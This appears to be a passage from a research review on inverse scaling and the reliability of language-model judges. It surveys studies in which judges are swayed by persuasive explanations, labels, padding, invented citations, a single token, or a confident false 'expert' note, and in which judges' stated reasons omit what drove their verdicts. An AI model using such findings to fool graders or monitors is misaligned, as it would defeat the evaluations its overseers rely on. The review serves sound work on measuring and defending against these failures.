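For one task, the entrants negated ordinary multiple-choice questions. One question is about a cat whose body temperature is below average. The choices for completing "it isn't in" are "danger" and "safe ranges", and the correct one is "safe ranges". A reader who skips over the "n't" will choose "danger", because that is the sensible ending without the negation.

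McKenzie and colleagues explain the result with a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the one the model should do. Here, that means answering the question without the negation. A small model can't do either task, so it guesses. A larger model can do the easier one, so it picks the wrong ending more often than it would by guessing. This is close to the plausibility heuristic, since the answer to the easier question is also the one that sounds right. Other tasks in the contest had other explanations. In some, for example, models repeated a familiar text when told to change it.

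Some of these trends reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested models with up to 540 billion parameters. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell up to a certain model size and then rose again, though on four it kept falling. The noisy channel illustration would produce the same U shape, because in it models develop a sense of plausibility before the ability to check. The reversals also make a decline over one range of sizes weak evidence about larger models.

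The contest doesn't show how common inverse scaling is, because the entrants were looking for tasks on which larger models fail.

### Ordinary benchmarks

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) examines how common it is on tests that weren't designed to detect it. The paper compares 19 models that answer questions about images. The models came from four families and had from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Each answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, which sort their questions into categories such as organic chemistry or jigsaw puzzles.

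The team compared every pair of models within a family on every category with at least 20 questions. They calculated:

net = questions that only the smaller model got right − questions that only the larger model got right

A comparison counted as inverse scaling if the smaller model answered at least 5 more questions correctly than the larger one. On the 150 jigsaw questions, for example, Qwen3-VL-4B was right and Qwen3-VL-32B wrong on 44, while the reverse happened on 11. The smaller model therefore answered 33 more questions correctly, which made it 22 percentage points more accurate.

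The smaller model led by five or more questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in 74.8%, and the remaining 21.6% were ties or leads of fewer than five questions for the smaller model. A buyer who knew nothing else about two models would still be wise to pick the larger one.

Some of the 375 cases are probably due to chance. Only 133 passed the usual threshold for significance, even before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. But 13 categories showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four families, which chance doesn't easily explain. Most of the 375 cases came from intermediate steps in size. When the team compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one scored at least five questions higher in 9 of 666 comparisons.

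Saxena and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Wrong labels could make a larger model's correct answers look like errors. Three of the researchers checked 127 of the questions and judged that 84% were genuine errors by the larger model.
- Some of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and so may be effectively smaller than they look. Leaving these out reduced the number of cases to 193.
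- The models had answered without reasoning. When both models in each case reasoned in writing first, about a quarter of the cases remained.

They proposed two more explanations without testing them. Larger models' training data might include material that makes them worse on particular categories, or larger models might be more likely to choose plausible wrong options. They suggested the second explanation mainly for two benchmarks that require a lot of knowledge, which supplied 202 of the 375 cases. Testing it would require rating how plausible each wrong option is and checking whether larger models choose the more plausible ones when they err.

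The benchmark with the highest rate of inverse scaling showed it in 14.4% of comparisons. Plausible options seem less likely to explain this result, because the questions involve skills such as assembling jigsaws and combining several views of a scene, and it isn't obvious what would make one wrong jigsaw piece seem more plausible than another. A more basic problem with perception may be responsible.

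### Problems on which long answers go wrong

Text models show a similar pattern, which *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) attributes to length. The study covers 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and 1,485 problems from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters were more accurate on average than those with at least 70 billion.

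The gap on these problems averaged 28.4 percentage points, but Hakim selected the problems because the small models had done better on them. With a limited number of large models, some problems would show a gap like this by chance.

Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to answer briefly. With the instruction, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The gap shrank by about two thirds, from 44.2 points to 14.8, but it didn't shrink on the reading problems. On mathematics and university-level science, the large models moved ahead of the small ones, but only 24 of the 115 problems came from those two collections.

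Hakim takes this as evidence that large models fail on these problems because they elaborate too much and make errors along the way. He calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound, because he chose the large models partly for this tendency. Two of the four also had fewer than 70 billion parameters, so they weren't large by the study's definition.

The large models had failed on these problems with the original prompt, so almost any new prompt might have improved their scores, just as people who do unusually badly on one exam tend to do better on the next. A control prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity would have shown how much of the gain was due to brevity.

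If Hakim is right, these failures have little to do with plausibility. A large model could reject the plausible wrong answer at first and then abandon the right one after further reasoning. Inverse scaling on a benchmark therefore isn't evidence of the plausibility heuristic unless someone has also varied how plausible the wrong answers are.

### False acceptances by judges of different sizes

The models in those two studies answered questions rather than judging answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Qwen2.5 judges of seven sizes wrongly accepted a response. The judges had a reference answer to compare each response with, and a careful judge would have rejected all of them.

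The table lists the false acceptances alongside two ordinary measures of quality. One is agreement with people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other is accuracy on VerifyBench, a separate benchmark for judges that compare answers with a reference.

| Judge size | False acceptances | Agreement with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Lowest | 0.10 | 55 |
| 1.5B | High | 0.83 | 84 |
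| 3B | High | 0.82 | 88 |
| 7B | Low (12.6% on average) | 0.80 | 89 |
| 14B | Low | 0.88 | 92 |
| 32B | Rising again | 0.88 | 93 |
| 72B | High (66.8% on average) | 0.88 | 94 |

Accuracy on VerifyBench rose with every increase in model size, but the rate of false acceptances rose, fell and rose again. The largest judge was five points more accurate on VerifyBench than the 7-billion-parameter judge, yet it accepted about five times as many of the responses that it should have rejected. The 0.5-billion-parameter judge had a low rate of false acceptances, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's, so the low rate isn't evidence of accurate judgement.

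Zhao and colleagues tentatively explain the rise among the largest judges. These judges may solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. A better solver would match the reference more often and so wrongly accept more responses. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 88% of the responses to school mathematics problems, 79% for harder high-school problems and 54% for olympiad-level ones, which is the order we would expect if solving the problem led to acceptance. However, Llama 3 70B accepted slightly more as the problems got harder, so this can't fully explain how large judges behave.

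The judge would be making a mistake related to the plausibility heuristic, but not the same one, because the responses weren't convincing wrong answers. It would be assessing whether the reference is correct instead of whether the response is, and a stronger model can do that easier task more confidently.

Persuasion is closer to the plausibility heuristic. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive wording raised judges' scores for wrong mathematical solutions, and that larger judges weren't substantially more resistant.

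### Judges from 2024 and 2026

Developers choose between judges of different generations more often than between sizes of one model, so it matters whether newer judges still have the biases of older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five judges from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

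Each judge chose the better of two answers, before and after a change that was mostly irrelevant to quality. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing has changed, so the researchers subtracted that:

excess = share of verdicts that changed after the alteration − share that changed when the same prompt was sent again

An excess of 10 points means that the alteration changed 10 more verdicts per 100 than chance would. One test breaks the reasoning in the better answer but leaves the final result correct. The verdict should change in that test, so the excess instead measures how many verdicts wrongly stay the same.

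Averaged over 12 tests, the excess was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median 2026 judge. By this measure, the typical newer judge is no better than GPT-4o.

Only half of the tests have much to do with how reasonable an answer sounds:

| Alteration | Tests | Connection with plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reasoning with a correct result | 1 | Close: a judge may accept a bad argument because its conclusion is right |
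| An invented citation, on the worse or the better answer | 2 | Close: a citation makes a claim look supported |
| Padding, on the worse or the better answer | 2 | Partial: a longer answer can look more thorough |
| An emotional tone | 1 | Partial: the answer reads differently but makes the same claims |
| Order of the answers, names of famous models, a claimed majority, an irrelevant note, a note on identity, a neutral note | 6 | Little or none: the answers themselves stay the same |

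The clearest improvement was in resisting the effect of answer order, which has nothing to do with plausibility. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for the two older judges, but at most 6 for any of the newer ones. Reactions to tone and citations didn't weaken. Averaged over the other 11 alterations, GPT-4o was less affected than any of the five newer judges, with at most about 7.6 verdicts per 100 changed beyond chance, compared with at least 8.8 for each of them.

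That doesn't mean the newer judges are more easily fooled by a good impression. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas the 2026 judges mark them down, and all five changed too many verdicts when the better answer was padded. Adding citations to the better answer affected them too, though a judge might be right to distrust the citations, since they were invented and some were implausible. Judges seem to have gone from favouring padding and citations to penalising them. But a judge that rejects a correct answer because of its padding isn't checking the requirement either.

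The tone test is also hard to interpret. Both answers reach the correct result, and one is better only because it is clearer. A model rewrote them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which may also have made them less clear, so some of the changed verdicts could be justified.

Lukassen and colleagues say that they can't attribute differences between the judges to size, because most of the sizes are unknown. Their main subject gives a rough comparison, though. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. Four of these are based on Qwen models of known size:

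| Typed decision model | Size | Average excess | Accuracy on user questions, no alteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 4B | 13.4 | 65 |
| Tev1 | 4B | 11.7 | 66 |
| Perplexity Decider | 27B | 11.2 | 75 |
| Clef | 27B | 11.8 | 75 |

The larger models were about ten points more accurate than the smaller ones, but irrelevant changes affected them nearly as much. Different developers trained the four models, so this is only suggestive evidence about the effect of size.

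### Which findings conflict with the optimistic view

Much of this evidence is compatible with the view that larger judges rely less on plausibility. *PROBELM* measures whether a model can recognise what is plausible, and a judge could do that well without relying on plausibility in its judgements. The two studies of ordinary benchmarks found that larger models do worse on a small share of problems. This is consistent with Biskupski and Kleber's finding that larger judges are more accurate on average, but it means that a larger judge can have a higher average and still be worse on a particular category.

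The results for Qwen2.5 judges conflict less than they seem to. Wang's judges had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones accepted fewer wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues found the same over that range as a whole. Zhao's judges got worse only at 32 and 72 billion parameters, where the optimistic view rests on few comparisons within a single family. The 32-billion-parameter model showed slightly less belief bias than the 7-billion-parameter one, so a larger judge can be slightly less prone to one kind of error and more prone to another.

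JudgeBiasBench is harder to reconcile with this view, because citations and irrelevant detail rarely misled its strongest judges. But those features were mostly in the worse answer, where penalising them makes a judge more accurate. This effect can be large. The typed decision models had a median accuracy of 66% without a citation, 81% with one on the worse answer and 41% with one on the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues recommend putting each feature where it can mislead the judge, or on both answers. Until someone does this with the judges from JudgeBiasBench, we can't tell how much of the strong judges' advantage came from ignoring the features and how much from penalising them.

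The findings conflict most directly on text that argues for a wrong answer. Hwang and colleagues found little benefit from size, while in JUPE the larger Qwen3-VL judges shifted less towards acceptance when they saw an explanation. The tasks differ, since Hwang and colleagues used mathematical solutions and JUPE used images. But even the largest Qwen3-VL judge became much more lenient.

Evidence that size makes a judge *more* susceptible to plausibility is weaker. The best evidence comes from JUPE, where explanations affected the middle-sized Gemma 3 judge most. We would expect this if, as models grew, they developed a sense of plausibility before the ability to check. But the test was small, and the syllogism results for the same family suggested the opposite.

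## Whether reasoning or tools do what size does not

A judge may pass a plausible wrong answer because it can't find the error, or because it didn't look for an error it could have found. More parameters mainly help with the first problem. Two results provide some evidence of the second. GPT-4 caught many more failing outputs on LLMBar once the prompt stated a few general rules, and on JUPE an explanation made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accept more wrong answers to questions it could answer itself. In such cases, making the judge reason in writing or giving it tools may be cheaper than replacing it with a larger model.

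### Reasoning before the verdict

Bertolazzi and colleagues had their ten models judge the same syllogisms in two ways, once giving only a verdict and once reasoning step by step first. The table gives the content effect (CE), where 0 means that believability made no difference, and the accuracy:

| Model | CE, direct | CE, with reasoning | Accuracy (%), direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
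| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7 → 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 77.5 → 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 81.6 → 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 80.6 → 97.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 86.0 → 96.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 86.5 → 98.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9 → 95.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 81.0 → 89.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 86.7 → 94.7 |
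| Gemma 3 27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3 → 97.5 |

Reasoning lowered CE in nine of the ten models, and the average fell from 0.23 to 0.05. Size made much less difference. Without reasoning, the largest drop in CE from a family's smallest model to its largest was 0.13, in Qwen3. In all three families, the smallest model with reasoning was less biased and more accurate than the largest model without it.

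The parameters were the same with and without reasoning, so the smaller models already had what they needed to judge most of these arguments, but couldn't or didn't use it when they had to answer immediately. The steering vector that Bertolazzi and colleagues added to Qwen2.5-32B reduced CE about as much as reasoning did, but it barely changed accuracy, whereas reasoning raised accuracy by 13 points.

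Qwen3-32B is the exception. Reasoning raised its accuracy by almost five points but left its CE unchanged, because it helped about equally whether or not belief agreed with logic. The published percentages imply that the model rejected 9 of the 87 valid arguments with implausible conclusions when it answered directly and 11 when it reasoned. Its CE with reasoning was nearly the same when averaged over three prompt wordings, so an unlucky wording doesn't explain the result.

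Even where reasoning helped a lot, plausibility still seems to explain most of the remaining errors. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-32B misjudged 75 of the 384 test arguments when it answered directly and 23 after reasoning. Belief and logic conflicted in 73 of the 75 and in 22 of the 23.

Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will, either. With two of the three wordings of the request, Qwen2.5-7B mostly gave its verdict without any reasoning steps. Averaged over all three, its accuracy was about 75% with or without the request. Qwen3-4B also skipped the steps with one wording. A developer who relies on reasoning should check that the judge's output contains some.

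### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, and tested nine models. In some tests, the prompt asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In others, it left the length to the model, and the researchers compared the shorter and longer of five responses to the same question.

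Their simplest task is to count two things. The prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. The other tasks were predicting students' grades from their habits and solving logic puzzles, in which the model has to work out from a list of clues who has which property. The researchers describe three of the models in most detail:

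| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable at requested lengths, slight decline at its own | Fell from 70% to 30% at its own lengths, with five distractions |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% at requested lengths | Improved at requested lengths | Little change |
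| Predicting grades, without examples | Worse at requested lengths | No clear trend | Worse at requested lengths |
| Logic puzzles | Mixed at requested lengths, worse at its own | Mostly unclear at requested lengths, worse at its own | Worse, most of all at its own lengths |

The grades task is the closest to the plausibility heuristic. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were much poorer predictors. Showing it other students with their grades largely corrected this. Worked examples had also helped one of the judges of outdated internet standards.

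In a variant of the counting task, the question resembles a famous paradox. One version describes the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks only how many rooms there are. Models often tried to solve the paradox instead, replacing the question with a harder one that it resembled. Adding irrelevant sentences made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

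When the model chose how long to reason, the results are weaker evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because a model that is already failing at a problem may write more as a result. The researchers saw a lot of self-doubt and aimless checking in the longest attempts at the puzzles. Requesting a length avoids most of this problem. The declines were less consistent in those tests, although Claude Opus 4 still got worse at counting.

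Longer reasoning did not generally reduce accuracy. Accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic and declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, where larger models had done worse. Larger models and longer reasoning therefore seem to fail on different problems, which supports using reasoning where size fails.

None of these tasks involved judging somebody else's answer. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them, so we can't tell from the study whether current models still behave this way.

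### Instructions to be careful

Instructions are the cheapest safeguard to add. Cai and colleagues added one sentence at a time to the prompts of ten JUPE judges, which then assessed answers with persuasive explanations. The table gives the average shares of wrong answers (CRR) and correct answers (IRR) that they rejected. The criterion c and discriminability d′ come from those averages, so they are approximate:

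| Condition | CRR (%) | IRR (%) | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2 | 22.5 | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| Explanation, nothing added | 24.4 | 11.3 | −0.95 | 0.52 |
| "Be conservative" in accepting the answer | 30.4 | 14.3 | −0.79 | 0.55 |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5 | 13.3 | −0.86 | 0.51 |
| Warning that the explanation may bias you | 25.3 | 11.7 | −0.93 | 0.53 |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2 | 11.2 | −0.94 | 0.55 |
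| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2 | 11.8 | −0.94 | 0.49 |

Telling judges to be conservative raised the share of wrong answers they rejected by 6 percentage points (a 25% relative increase), and telling them to answer first raised it by 3 points (13%). With either instruction, judges still caught far fewer wrong answers than they did without explanations. The warnings and the summary made almost no difference on average.

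Cai and colleagues also report that the two better instructions raised acceptance of correct answers by 11% and 12%. They measure these gains against the judges' verdicts without explanations, but measure the gain on wrong answers against verdicts with explanations alone. Against that second baseline, acceptance of correct answers fell by 3 and 2 points. The judges had become somewhat stricter about correct and wrong answers alike, and d′ hardly changed.

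The gains also varied widely between judges. Gemma 3 4B and 12B account for nearly three quarters of the total gain from the conservative instruction. The 12B model's rejection of wrong answers rose from 25.8% to 48.5%, but its rejection of correct answers also rose, from 9.8% to 24.8%. The other eight judges gained about two points on average, and InternVL3.5-8B lost one.

Gemini 3 Flash did better when instructed to answer first. It rejected 37.4% of the wrong answers instead of 30.8%, while its rejection rate for correct ones rose only from 5.2% to 5.4%. No other judge showed such a clear gain with so small a rise in rejected correct answers.

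The test probably understates what answering first can do. The judges had to reply with a single letter, and the commercial ones ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so most of them had nowhere to work out an answer of their own. Cai and colleagues did let six open judges reason in writing before the verdict, in a separate test that scored verdicts from 0 (definitely incorrect) to 1 (definitely correct):

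| Judge's method | Wrong answer, alone → with plain explanation | Correct answer, alone → with plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.56 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.83 |
| Reasoning first | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.86 |

With reasoning, the explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers slightly less, by 0.12 instead of 0.14. But the judges gave higher ratings to begin with, so wrong answers with explanations still ended up rated higher than they were without reasoning. The gap between correct and wrong answers didn't widen.

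This falls far short of the improvement on syllogisms. One likely reason is that a syllogism contains everything needed to judge it, so a judge can reach the right verdict by working carefully through the text. But a judge that has misread a chart can reason carefully from the wrong numbers. The judges were also different models, none with more than 32 billion parameters, so the difference in tasks may not be the whole explanation.

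### What a judge's stated reasons leave out

Developers might hope to catch the heuristic by reading the reasons that judges give. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether those reasons mention a factor that had changed the verdict.

They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt labelled each text with its supposed author or date, and the judge chose the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it had the favoured label than when the second text had it:

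| Favoured label, and the other label | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025, written in 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human, language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Human, unknown source | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Language model, unknown source | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With only 100 pairs, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but all 16 go in the same direction. In a further comparison on the everyday questions, GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those from an unknown source by 18 points.

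The largest difference was for GPT-4o, which chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 pairs when that answer had the newer date and in 42 when it had the older one. At least 30 verdicts must therefore have depended on the labels. Yet neither judge mentioned a label in its reasons in any condition. The reasons were about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

The prompt for the everyday questions asked the judges to consider correctness and clarity and to be brief, so they had little reason to mention a date. Using the label was also sometimes reasonable, since an explanation written in 2025 may well be more accurate than one from 1950. But a developer could not have told from the judges' stated reasons that the labels affected their judgements.

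Longer explanations may not solve this. Marioriyad and colleagues describe experiments in which Chen and others put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. Reasoning models often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their chains of thought. The absence of an irrelevant feature from a judge's explanation is therefore poor evidence that the feature had no effect. Changing the feature and asking again, as in a matched pair, is a much better test.

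### Judges that can run their own checks

An agent judge can use tools to open files, query a database or run tests on the work it is judging. Being able to check the result directly ought to make it depend less on plausibility. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false assessment from someone else could still change the judge's verdict.

The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from five collections covering databases, file systems, web research, terminal commands and software repair, and separate programs checked whether each task had succeeded. Each judge assessed every item three times, and its majority answer counted as its verdict. Each judge then repeated the process with an added note in which a domain expert confidently reached the opposite verdict.

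In one task, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, Sonnet 4.6 counted the new rows, checked individual records and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the work with a confidence of 0.70, writing that it deferred to the expert.

The note overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts in every collection, up to 40% in the worst case. A much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the work, still overturned about one in ten.

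The researchers varied the note's wording in a separate test to find out which features of the note influenced the judge. The judge, Sonnet 4.6, had to list the types of error in a failed attempt. It listed many more when the note asserted that they were present than when the note only asked it to check for them. Confident wording and an expert source increased the effect. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler of the same length. The result was similar in JUPE's controls, where on average explanations made judges more likely to accept an answer only when the explanations supported it.

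### How agent judges go wrong

Brown and colleagues had three models compare each harmful change of verdict with the judge's run without the note and sort it into one of three types. In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's cases and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then overruled itself. The smaller judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented a reason for the new verdict. Opus was also one of the three sorting models and settled any three-way disagreements.

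In one case where the judge stopped early, the agent had analysed 12 invented employees instead of the real database. Without a note, the judge counted about 240,000 current salaries in the real tables and marked the work as 25% complete. When a note claimed that the work was complete, the judge never looked at the real tables and marked it as 95% complete.

The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for more steps. These correlations were only about 0.2, and those for the other two judges were negative. They also don't show that investigating makes a judge change a correct verdict, because a judge that finds evidence against the note has a reason to keep looking.

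This may not be the plausibility heuristic. The judge couldn't know that the note was false, and a person might also doubt their own checks after hearing that an expert disagreed. The faulty record in the study of outdated standards raised the same problem. In four of the five collections, the notes also got judges to fail good work more easily than to pass bad work, whereas the usual worry about plausibility is that judges will pass bad work. The study does show that a judge can collect the right evidence and still not base its verdict on it.

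The experiment compared judges with and without the note, and all of them had tools. It therefore shows that tools don't remove the problem, but not how much they help. It also provides little evidence about size, because the sizes of the two Claude models are unknown.

### Defending against a false assessment

Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards with Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was false when the judge had been right and true when the judge had been wrong. The table shows how often the judge gave way in each case:

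| Safeguard | Correct verdicts that a false note overturned (%) | Wrong verdicts that a true note corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 |
| One line saying not to defer to earlier reviews | 5 | 12 |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8 | 13 |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16 | 19 |
| Second pass to check any "fail" verdict | 16 | 29 |

The single line worked best against false notes, but it also made the judge ignore many true ones. At these rates, and if the notes always disagree with the judge, adding the line improves overall accuracy only when the judge would be right more than about 58% of the time without the notes.

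The corrections are also less valuable than they look. The researchers attributed only about a third of them to better investigation, and found that in most of the rest the judge had not really done a better job. They wrote the single line and the advice knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so both would probably work less well against something unexpected.

### Choosing a safeguard

If a program can determine whether an output meets a requirement, its result should decide that part of the verdict. If a language model judge receives the result only as evidence, the judge can overrule it, as Sonnet 4.6 did with the 200 customer records.

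The evidence that reasoning before the verdict helps is strongest for problems that contain everything needed to solve them, such as syllogisms. Reasoning also helped somewhat when the judge checked lists of requirements, particularly one requirement at a time. There is little evidence that it helps with questions about images. Reasoning costs more per verdict, but a small model that reasons may still be cheaper than a large one that doesn't.

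A simpler option is to remove what sways the judge. The developer can leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt, and the explanation too if only the final answer matters. In JUPE this would have raised the ten judges' rejection of wrong answers from 24.4% to 40.2%, far more than any added sentence did. It would also have raised their rejection of correct answers from 11.3% to 22.5%, so the better choice depends on which mistake is worse. The explanation has to stay when the judge is assessing the reasoning itself.

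The balance also depends on how many outputs are wrong. The conservative instruction made Gemma 3 12B reject about 23 more of every 100 wrong answers and 15 more of every 100 correct ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the model would catch about 114 more errors and reject 75 more correct answers. If only 100 were wrong, it would catch about 23 more errors and reject 135 more correct answers.

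That calculation is possible only when a test reports results for wrong and correct answers separately. Cai and colleagues point out how other measures can mislead:

- Accuracy lets the two kinds of error cancel, as it did in JUPE's main results.
- Precision, the share of rejected answers that are really wrong, can be perfect for a judge that catches almost nothing. A judge that rejects only two answers scores 100% if both are wrong.
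- The share of correct rejections that an explanation overturns depends on how many there were. It is 50% for a judge that loses 40 of 80 and also for one that loses 2 of 4.

Brown and colleagues' rate of overturned verdicts has the same limitation as the last of these, because it excludes items the judge initially got wrong. A developer comparing two agent judges would also need to know how often each is right without a note.
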